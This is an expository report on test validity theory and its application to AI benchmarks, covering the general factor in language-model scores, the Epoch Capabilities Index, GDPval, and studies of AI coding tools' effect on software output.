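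Samuel Messick (1989) and later Michael Kane held that validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score rather than to the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes Kane's approach in four steps. The researcher states the conclusion they want to draw, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each one, and narrows the conclusion to fit the evidence.

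A mercury thermometer was therefore valid for checking a bath long before anyone had a valid thermometer for a furnace. This also explains why Regnault could legitimately use mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer, to measure the temperature of the air in some thin tubes, even though his own results had discredited mercury. The tubes held little air, and mercury is accurate enough at low temperatures.

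Kane's account often avoids circularity by requiring a more modest claim. An employer, for instance, can claim only that a test predicts supervisors' ratings. This is less useful to someone who wants to know what intelligence is.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a much simpler definition in *The concept of validity* (2004). A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By this definition, thermoscopes were valid from the beginning, because temperature was real and made the fluid rise, whether or not anyone could prove it. Evidence that breaks the circle has to be causal. A researcher might change the attribute but not the test, for instance by heating the bath, and see whether the reading changes.

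Borsboom's causal account identifies what a correlation leaves out, but it doesn't settle whether a scale has equal units or whether the score also reflects other causes. The alcohol thermometer passes his test, yet it reads 44 where mercury reads 50. A thermoscope passes even though air pressure also moves the fluid. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary, since the first is about what validity is and the second is about how to justify a conclusion.

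### Freiesleben's case for networks in AI testing

Researchers often name benchmarks for large language models after human abilities such as reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that they should use Cronbach and Meehl's account to validate these benchmarks. He finds Borsboom's account too demanding because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and because studies of models' internal mechanisms have mainly explained narrow behaviours such as addition. He thinks Messick and Kane offer too little guidance about what "reasoning" means. A nomological network supplies that meaning, and it is easier to test on AI than on people because one model can take any number of benchmarks.

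Freiesleben recommends drawing up the network before writing the tests. This might have helped the employer whose test left out skill with people. His example starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities with narrow tasks at the bottom and a general factor at the top. The researcher writes benchmarks for each task, combines them into a score for reasoning, and checks whether, as the theory predicts, this score correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, the benchmarks or the theory may be wrong, and he would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

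The trouble is that a network can fit the data perfectly and still miss its target. Suppose a researcher expects reasoning and working memory to correlate 0.5 across models, and emotional intelligence to be unrelated to both. Suppose also that the "reasoning" benchmarks really measure how familiar a model is with similar puzzles from its training data, and the "memory" benchmarks how familiar it is with similar passages. Each benchmark has a weight of 0.9 on what it really measures, and the two kinds of familiarity happen to correlate 0.5. Then:

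two reasoning benchmarks: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

one reasoning and one memory benchmark: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41

If familiarity has nothing to do with the emotional intelligence scores, those correlations are zero. Tests that measured genuine reasoning and working memory equally well would produce the same numbers. The benchmarks pass every check, although none of them measures reasoning.

Borsboom argued that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if reasoning does cause the scores, the expected correlations should appear, so checking for them can at least expose a bad benchmark. If no such cause exists, he thinks the fit still partly justifies using words like "reasoning" to describe models. The first half of this reply is convincing, but the second is weaker because the fit in the example supports "familiarity" just as well, and someone who relied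 on the word "reasoning" would expect the model to cope with unfamiliar puzzles.

Giving the models new kinds of puzzles would expose the difference. Cronbach and Meehl's account allows this, since they list experiments among the ways to validate a test. Freiesleben also wants scores checked against real tasks, such as filling in tax forms. The objection is therefore most serious for a network made up almost entirely of test scores. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory came largely from correlations among human tests, so borrowing it for AI may also import the circularity that Akbay criticised.

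### Methods that share an assumption

Wimsatt's robustness, which is agreement between methods that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way, would help. In an example from Chang's history, the potter Josiah Wedgwood inferred the temperature of very hot furnaces from how much a piece of clay shrank. His critics had other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring the expansion of air. NYU's slides quote Chang's judgement that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another. That agreement was evidence because an error in the assumed law of cooling would be unlikely to match an error in the assumed expansion of air.

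Agreement means much less when methods share an assumption. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, a common bias can keep individual errors from cancelling out when researchers average their measurements. Suppose n methods are equally accurate and the errors of any two correlate ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of this many fully independent methods:

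n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Methods used | Worth, if errors correlate 0 | Worth, if errors correlate 0.2 | Worth, if errors correlate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| no limit | no limit | 5 | 2 |

If the errors of ten methods correlate at 0.5, the ten together provide less evidence than two independent methods would, and adding more hardly helps. School grades, occupational status and earlier intelligence tests all depend partly on schooling, so together they provide less evidence about a new test than three independent checks would.

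Methods don't need to be free of theory to be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the worry that it is circular to use a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated, since the thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated. The experimenter can avoid the circularity by first checking the thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which relies on pressure instead of expansion.

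### Where mental traits differ from temperature

Regnault could reject mercury thermometers because a bath has only one temperature, so two thermometers that disagree can't both be right. But two intelligence tests might correctly give a child different scores, if one measures skill with words and the other skill with shapes. Psychologists are trying to find out whether intelligence has a single value for each person, so they can't assume it does when they test their instruments.

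Mental testing also has no fixed point like the melting point of ice. An IQ of 100 is the average of a particular group, and that average can change when the group does. Testers have no definition like Thomson's to give the scale equal units, so Terman and Merrill had to assume a normal curve. The psychologist Joel Michell argues that his colleagues have never seriously tested whether mental attributes are quantities at all. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that psychologists test this indirectly whenever they check whether a statistical model that treats an attribute as a quantity fits people's answers.

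Another difference is that anyone can heat a single bath and watch the thermometer rise, whereas intelligence researchers mostly compare different people at one time. Borsboom and colleagues, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that a model of differences between people doesn't show what causes changes within one person. Researchers can try to raise someone's intelligence, but practice may raise the score without affecting anything else, a problem physicists didn't have with thermometers. Cronbach and Meehl suggest checking whether other things improve too. If coaching raises schoolwork as well as test scores, the test may be measuring intellectual functioning, but a rise in scores alone is evidence against that.

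Intelligence may still be measurable despite these differences. Thermometry took about two and a half centuries to get from the thermoscope to Thomson's 1854 definition, and for most of that time critics could have made similar complaints about it. But some concepts may never have a single correct scale. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt give poverty and the quality of PhD programmes as examples, because each covers many things whose importance depends on why we are measuring them. If intelligence is such a concept, a better theory could improve tests of particular abilities, but people would still have to decide how much each ability should count.

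## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to AI models, with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of school arithmetic word problems, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. A table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark is the same kind of data that psychologists get when they give several tests to a group of people.

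Scores on different benchmarks usually correlate positively, so they yield a general factor. This factor is not evidence of "artificial general intelligence", which often means a system that matches humans at most tasks. A collection of very weak models would also produce a general factor, as long as some were worse at everything than others.

### Hundreds of models, but few unrelated ones

The best-known early study is by Ilić and Gignac (2024), *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were near-copies of one another, so Ilić and Gignac reduced the sample to 591, mainly by treating models with similar names and the same number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) as duplicates.

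The study used 12 tests, nine of them built from MMLU questions. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

The tests were less varied than you might expect from their number. Three of them, on law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. None tested spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the factor. They also removed some questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of the test they belonged to, which resembles Terman's rule for choosing tasks.

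Their planned analysis also failed. They had expected four narrower abilities below the general factor, following the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, but that model produced impossible negative variances. The model they reported has one narrower factor, for reading and knowledge, and allows three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explain. They chose this model after seeing the data, so its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

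A sample of 591 is large by the standards of psychology, but some of the models may be related, and similar names are a poor guide to which ones are. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face. Many entries are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Suppose 600 models come from 30 base models, with 20 versions of each, and the scores of two versions of the same base correlate 0.8. The formula given earlier for methods that share errors implies that an average over all 600 is only as precise as one over about 37 unrelated models. Correlations lose precision in a similar way.

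Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) got a different result in a smaller study. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. But with about as many tasks as models, a factor analysis can easily pick up chance patterns in the sample.

Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. A model might answer MMLU questions well because it can work out the answers or because its training text covered the material. The size of the factor doesn't help to distinguish these explanations. Intelligence tests have long had the same problem, since scores may reflect schooling as well as intelligence.

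### How much of the factor is model size

Larger models generally do better, so the factor might simply track size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, it correlated 0.54 with the number of parameters, so size accounted for 29% of its variance. Most of the improvement with size came below about 10 billion parameters.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined the correlations between test scores for 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The tests were 19 parts of a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, which includes puzzles about shuffled objects, sarcasm and logical fallacies. The average correlation was 0.64, and one factor accounted for 72% of the communal variance, which is the variance the tests shared through the factors.

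Kearns then subtracted from each score the part predictable from the model's size, and the average correlation fell to 0.48. If all 19 tests correlated equally, the first component would account for 66% of the variance before the adjustment and 51% after it, by the formula at the beginning of this report. So size explains part of the positive manifold, but much of it remains among models of the same size.

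The thesis draws a stronger conclusion, that the dominant factor is an illusion produced by size. When Kearns built size into the factor model, the 72% factor gave way to three factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the communal variance. However, this model also transformed the scores. Ignoring a correction for guessing, the transformation is the logit:

logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score))

The transformation stretches differences near 0 and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 60%. Kearns also fitted a model to the transformed scores without including size, and its three main factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference to the split. The model lets its factors correlate with one another, so a higher-level general factor could reappear, as it did with Thurstone's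 abilities.

A general factor that correlates closely with model size could still be real. If extra parameters make a model better at everything, size is a cause of general ability, and adjusting for size removes part of what the researcher wanted to measure. If developers with larger models also have better training data, the correlation with size may be due to the data. Separating these explanations requires models that differ in size but not in training.

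With 4,395 models, even the weakest correlation, 0.11, is statistically significant. But the sample contains only openly available models, many of them related, and it can't show whether the pattern extends beyond multiple-choice puzzles. Hardy and colleagues analyzed several benchmarks from the leaderboard and found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the answers well. Answers to some questions remained related after accounting for these factors, which suggests that the benchmarks also contain redundant questions or other quirks.

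### A decline that rests on four models

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked at better-known models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Among the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, or 77% after adjusting for release date. The sample runs from Llama 2, released in 2023, to much stronger models such as o1-preview. A wide range of ability raises correlations, just as a narrow range among people already hired lowers them, so the 90% isn't directly comparable with figures from human samples.

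Krakauer also divided the models by period and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 into 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall after early 2024 as a sign that developers had begun to specialise, for instance by training models to reason at length before answering. That is plausible, but the 64% figure is almost no evidence for it. If four models were scored on four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variance on average, because scores from so few models often correlate by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test. The drop from 92% to 80% is a little more informative, but those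 figures come from only eight and seven models.

Another argument for specialisation uses the correlations that remain after removing the general factor from the 19 models' scores. The ten correlations averaged −0.24 and seven were negative, from which Krakauer infers that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But removing the factor would produce about this average even if no skill came at another's expense. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average from its five standardised scores. Each model's remainders must then add up to roughly zero. If the remainders are equally variable across benchmarks, their average correlation must be about −1/4.

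Some individual pairs of benchmarks still correlated. MATH, a set of competition problems, correlated 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K correlated 0.53 with HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. These correlations suggest that there are narrower groups of abilities, like those found in human test batteries, but 19 models are too few to establish this.

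### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Krakauer had to leave 20 of 39 models out of the main analysis because they lacked a score on at least one of the five benchmarks. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once models nearly max them out, and old models were never tested on the new ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to put models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. The approach, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses models tested on both old and new benchmarks to link those tested only on one or the other.

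According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score depends on a model's capability and on the benchmark's difficulty and slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the benchmark scores, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

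Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. For a model at 150, the gap between capability and difficulty is 4.6, so the expected scores are:

WeirdML: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)) ≈ 59%

ARC-AGI: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 72%

For a model at 130, the same formula gives 23% on WeirdML and 4% on ARC-AGI. The 20-point difference in the index corresponds to a difference of 36 percentage points on WeirdML and 68 on ARC-AGI.

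Taking the logit of both sides gives a version of the factor equation:

logit(expected score) = slope × capability − slope × difficulty

The slope corresponds to a factor loading, and capability is the single factor. The index therefore assumes one dimension and can't by itself show that models have one underlying ability. It would give every model a capability score even if the benchmarks drew on overlapping sets of many separate abilities, as in Thomson's model. Epoch finds that the predicted scores match the real ones well, which is good evidence that one number summarises the scores.

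Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares its index to an IQ test and says it is designed to capture a broad, underlying capability. Its page of benchmark curves explains that when a curve is steep, "a little extra intelligence goes a long way". A steep curve shows only that a slightly higher index goes with a much higher score. Calling the index intelligence treats it as a cause of the scores, which the calculation doesn't establish.

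### One ability, or many that improve together

Epoch AI looked for further dimensions in the same data with a principal component analysis, reported in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all its published weights were positive.

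Epoch filled each gap in the data using the five most similar models, which can strengthen existing patterns, so the share might have been somewhat different with complete data.

The second component, which Epoch called "Claudiness", was barely larger than one would expect from random data. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

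This led Epoch to ask why one dimension dominates. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and work on coding does nothing for mathematics, but developers with enough money improve them all because customers want them all.

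An underlying ability and differences in training budgets can produce identical correlations between benchmarks. Suppose half the variance in scores on each benchmark comes from how much a developer spends on training in general, and the other half is specific to that benchmark. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.5, just as they would if the shared half came from an underlying ability. In the spending case, the scores still have a common cause, but it is the developer's budget rather than the model's intelligence.

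Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on coding and computer use didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The evidence is weak partly because the top five models are successive products of one company, so a single quirk of Anthropic's training could appear in all five. A deep world could also contain a small dimension like this, since developers can add a speciality to a model with strong general ability.

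To tell the two explanations apart, Epoch proposes finding a benchmark that tests something unusual and hasn't leaked into training data, then checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. They should if one ability drives all the scores, but they should show little connection if developers improve each ability separately, because nobody would have worked on that skill.

Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when top models do badly on them, which would make exceptions look more common than they are.

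A developer could test for a shared ability more directly by training copies of one model on different subjects. If a copy trained only on programming improved at law and medicine as much as copies trained on those subjects, this would be evidence for a shared ability. If it improved only at programming, the general factor in published scores would be due more to the range of subjects developers choose to teach. Researchers can similarly check whether coaching for an intelligence test also improves a child's schoolwork, but with an AI model they can start again from an identical copy.

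The answer affects how well the index can predict performance on a new task. In the deep world, a high score is a good reason to expect success even if the developer never considered the task, while in the contingent world it is a good reason only if the developer trained for something similar.

### Models and benchmarks that shape each other

Human testing has some of these problems, but they are much worse in AI testing. A developer can prepare a model for dozens of benchmarks at once, whereas a pupil may practise for a single examination. Some questions also end up in training data, so a model may remember an answer instead of working it out. Epoch accepts that its index will overestimate models whose developers optimise for certain benchmarks. If well-funded developers do this for all benchmarks, preparation becomes a shared cause of high scores across them.

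Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Krakauer points out that this could make benchmark scores correlate without any shared mechanism of thought. A model trained on more of that text may know more law and more medicine, even though knowing law doesn't help it with medicine. Newer models also tend to beat older ones at nearly everything, which partly explains the positive manifold in samples that cover several years.

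Researchers replace a benchmark when every model scores close to 0 or 100% on it, because it can no longer separate them. Epoch looks for benchmarks that models haven't yet mastered and includes some older ones to extend the scale. As a result, a general factor describes only the differences between the models in the sample. If all of them are equally bad at noticing when a user has misunderstood something, that weakness won't affect the factor, however much it matters to users.

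A model's score also depends on which fields the benchmarks cover. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows this by recalculating the index using only benchmarks from one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. There is no neutral mix of benchmarks to settle how much mathematics should count towards general capability. Terman and Wechsler had to make similar choices, but unlike their test-takers, AI models have developers who can respond to the choice.

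### Whether equal steps are equal gains

People use the index both to rank models and to judge how fast AI is improving. Epoch says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and that a change in the trend indicates faster or slower progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this.

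A relatively minor objection, according to the essay, is that the size of a step depends on the logistic curve in the formula, and other curves fit about as well. Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark. On the logistic curve, the capability gap between the first two equals the gap between the last two. If scores instead rise in a straight line with capability, the second gap is only about two-thirds as large as the first, though the order of the models is the same.

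Epoch's own comparison illustrates the problem, since the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variance in benchmark scores and a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% explained 86.8%. Terman and Merrill had the same problem, because they could get equal units of intelligence only by assuming a normal curve.

The essay notes that the original index put the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at possibly twice the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later one less impressive. Epoch suggested that people had grown used to frequent releases, or that sparse data made the estimates for older models unreliable. Both explanations may be right, but the essay argues that there may be no true ratio between the two improvements.

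A greater concern in the essay is that benchmarks change along with the models, which could make progress falsely appear to accelerate. The index appears to rise faster from about the middle of 2024, when developers were introducing models that reason at length. New benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about one and a half times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. According to the essay, the meaning of "general capability" may have shifted towards what the new models did best, which would exaggerate their progress.

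As the essay says, this is far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be better at separating models. If so, the index could have corrected for their steeper slopes and measured a real acceleration. Both objections also matter much less for rankings. A model that does better than another on most benchmarks will come out ahead under any reasonable curve, even if nobody can say by how much.

### What evidence benchmark papers offer

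An index can only combine what its benchmarks measure, so it matters whether anyone has checked what they measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and even an argument that the design better captured what users wanted could count as evidence. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain.

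About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the others couldn't easily tell whether a small lead was just noise.

About 35% of the papers compared their results with another benchmark for a similar ability. This comparison is useful evidence if the benchmarks are independent, but 43% of the papers reused material from existing benchmarks. When a new benchmark shares material with an old one, agreement between them may be little better as evidence of validity than agreement between the 1937 Stanford-Binet and its predecessor.

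Benchmarks that reuse material can also inherit restrictions their designers never chose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles larger ones. A second benchmark drawn from the same competition would give similar results and fail to detect the same weakness.

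Comparing a benchmark with a more realistic setting could expose such gaps, and 31% of the papers made this comparison. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks consisted of complete real-world tasks.

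## AI benchmarks that stand for paid work

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a prominent attempt to build a benchmark from complete real-world tasks. A capability index that predicts GDPval scores may be measuring something that matters at work. But GDPval is also a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it may be so similar to other benchmarks that it is another test in the battery rather than an independent outcome.

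### How GDPval chooses and grades its tasks

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation qualified as computer-based if the language model GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital. The benchmark contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations.

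Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck, made by a professional. The average task would take an expert seven hours. One task, shown in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, is to draw a one-page stage plot for a touring band. The request specifies which of the five musicians sing, what they want to hear through their monitors, and how to number the inputs.

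To grade the answers, other experts from the same occupation rank unlabelled work by models and professionals. Each comparison takes over an hour. In the first results, which covered 220 tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December of that year.

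Like supervisors' ratings, these grades depend on what experts notice and value. Two experts agreed on a comparison only 71% of the time. Presentation also affected the grades. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including the layout, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Clear slides are part of many jobs, but a grader may spot a badly placed text box more easily than a wrong assumption in a spreadsheet.

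GDPval's content is therefore much closer to paid work than an exam's, but its format is still that of a test, like the hands-on tests that soldiers take. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that each request supplies the full context and that the model can't ask questions. They also left out tasks that require proprietary software, extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people. Models did worse in an experiment that gave them less context, so working out what a client wants is difficult for them, and the main benchmark mostly removes that difficulty.

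Some testers have included GDPval in their test batteries. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, runs its own version on the 220 public tasks. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the company added this version to its Intelligence Index when it removed tests of general knowledge, competition mathematics and competition coding. A later version of the test had a weight of 20%, the largest in the index, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Because the index includes these scores, they can't serve as independent support for it.

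Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists GDPval outside the index, although other tests of knowledge work make up a quarter of it. GDPval's scale once placed professionals' work at about 1000, but it now sets a DeepSeek model at 1600. The scores therefore show which models' work the judges prefer, but don't directly compare that work with a professional's.

### What release dates explain

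Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether benchmarks of this kind measure anything that the other benchmarks in a battery don't. The data came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks were economic: a test of work in a computer terminal, two tests in which a model uses tools to help customers, and GDPval. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

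Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. File records show that Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the data but deposited it publicly only afterwards. These records are weaker evidence than advance registration, though Zhu reports the two hypotheses that failed.

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu extracted three factors and added up the squared loadings on each, which gave 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32. The first factor accounted for 7.79 out of a total of 10.45, or 74.5% of the common variance.

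Part of this dominance could come from newer models being better at everything. Zhu therefore adjusted for release date as Kearns had adjusted for model size, by subtracting the predictable part of each score, and then repeated the factor analysis. If two benchmarks correlate r with each other and d with release date, the correlation after this adjustment is

(r − d²) / (1 − d²)

With r = 0.79 and d = 0.7, the correlation falls to 0.30/0.51, or about 0.59. If d were 0.89, it would fall almost to zero, because the shared trend would explain nearly all the agreement.

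In Zhu's data, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 points was just short of the 15 points Zhu had specified in advance, but this matters little because the 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, which is consistent with anything from no effect to a large one. With one row per underlying model, the drop was 24.1 points.

Adjusting for release date, like adjusting for model size, may remove real differences in ability along with any irrelevant trend. The adjustment is more useful to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month, since their release dates can't explain the differences between them.

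### Why two tests of the same benchmarks disagreed

Zhu tested whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own after the date adjustment. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the components of the real data with those of random data of the same size. Only the first component was larger than chance would produce, so there was no separate economic factor.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, with loadings between 0.50 and 1.01. But a test of broad factual knowledge loaded 0.69 on that factor, higher than two of the economic benchmarks, so "economic ability" would be a doubtful name for it.

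In the predictive test, Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors computed from them. Zhu recomputed the factors in each round without the models whose scores were being predicted, so those scores couldn't influence the result.

| Information used for the prediction | Variance explained in economic benchmarks |
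|---|---|
| Release date and model scale | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven | 81% |

In ridge regression, a linear method that limits the size of the weights, using the three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), where 1 is the total variance of a benchmark. The error instead increased by 0.18 or 0.23 with methods based on decision trees, which split the models into groups by their scores.

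Zhu gives good reasons to prefer the linear result. The tree methods predicted less accurately in both versions, and 96 configurations is a small sample for them. But the apparent advantage of several factors depends on the choice of method, which Zhu's plan hadn't specified.

The two tests can disagree without either being wrong, because the structural test detects only much larger effects. Suppose all twelve benchmarks depend on a general ability with a weight of 0.85, and the four economic ones also depend on persistence with a weight of 0.35. Economic benchmarks then correlate 0.845 with one another, and all other pairs correlate about 0.72. The second component has a variance of 0.52, but Zhu's rule required more than 1.57, so the structural test would not detect persistence. Yet the average of the other eleven benchmarks would explain 76% of the variance in an economic benchmark, and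 giving the other three economic benchmarks their own weight would raise this to 81%.

Zhu's data probably don't contain such a neat economic ability. Using three factors also improved the linear predictions for the eight other benchmarks, and by slightly more on average than for the economic ones. The battery seems to have some structure that a single index misses, but that structure isn't specific to paid work.

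Academic benchmarks alone might have predicted less well than the 77% suggests, because the eleven benchmarks behind each prediction included the other three economic ones. More importantly, as Zhu stresses, both tests use only leaderboard scores. A high correlation between GDPval and the other benchmarks could mean that general ability matters at work, or that GDPval measures the same skills as exams. If all twelve benchmarks give models complete instructions, neither test can show which models cope best when a manager's instructions are incomplete.

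### From writing code to releasing software

In software development, researchers can measure outcomes besides benchmark scores, because programmers leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same period might have been using AI privately.

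Developers who had adopted every generation of tools made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that users can install). These figures slightly exaggerate the gap between commits and releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for the newest agents, which work on their own and can't publish software directly. Without those agents, the increase in commits was 140%.

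The fall from 140% to 30% doesn't mean that the models are bad at coding. Demirer and colleagues suggest that people remain a bottleneck because they still have to review and release the code. Their estimates imply that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simple version with one stage and equal weights,

output = (½a⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where a is the amount of code and h is human effort on everything else. If a rises from 1 to 2.4 and h stays at 1, output rises by only 23%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by just 26%. A perfect measure of coding ability could therefore rise steeply while releases hardly changed.

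Commits are the most similar to coding benchmarks, because both measure code that completes a defined piece of work. Releases also depend on testing, planning and deciding what to build. Public use has even less in common with benchmarks. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose across several major marketplaces, but their total use in the first three months after launch didn't. The new apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

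Results from a single company are more favourable. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. They measured output in pull requests, the sets of changes that developers submit for review. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

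The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, so the extra work wasn't obviously bad. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median one grew from 35 to 61 lines. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 50% to individual developers' use of AI. The rest came from changes that affected everyone at once, some of which may also have been due to AI.

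Pull requests are real work, but they were also the company's official target, and counting them doesn't measure how useful each change was. Quality checks had also changed: the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If AI reviewers miss the same mistakes that AI programmers make, some faults will go unnoticed and nobody will undo them. He and colleagues accept that their figures could miss defects and hard-to-maintain code.

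AI increased output by 44% in newer codebases, but only by a statistically uncertain 12% in those created before 2022. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. Still, a benchmark of small, self-contained coding tasks could easily overstate how much a model would help with an old and complicated system.

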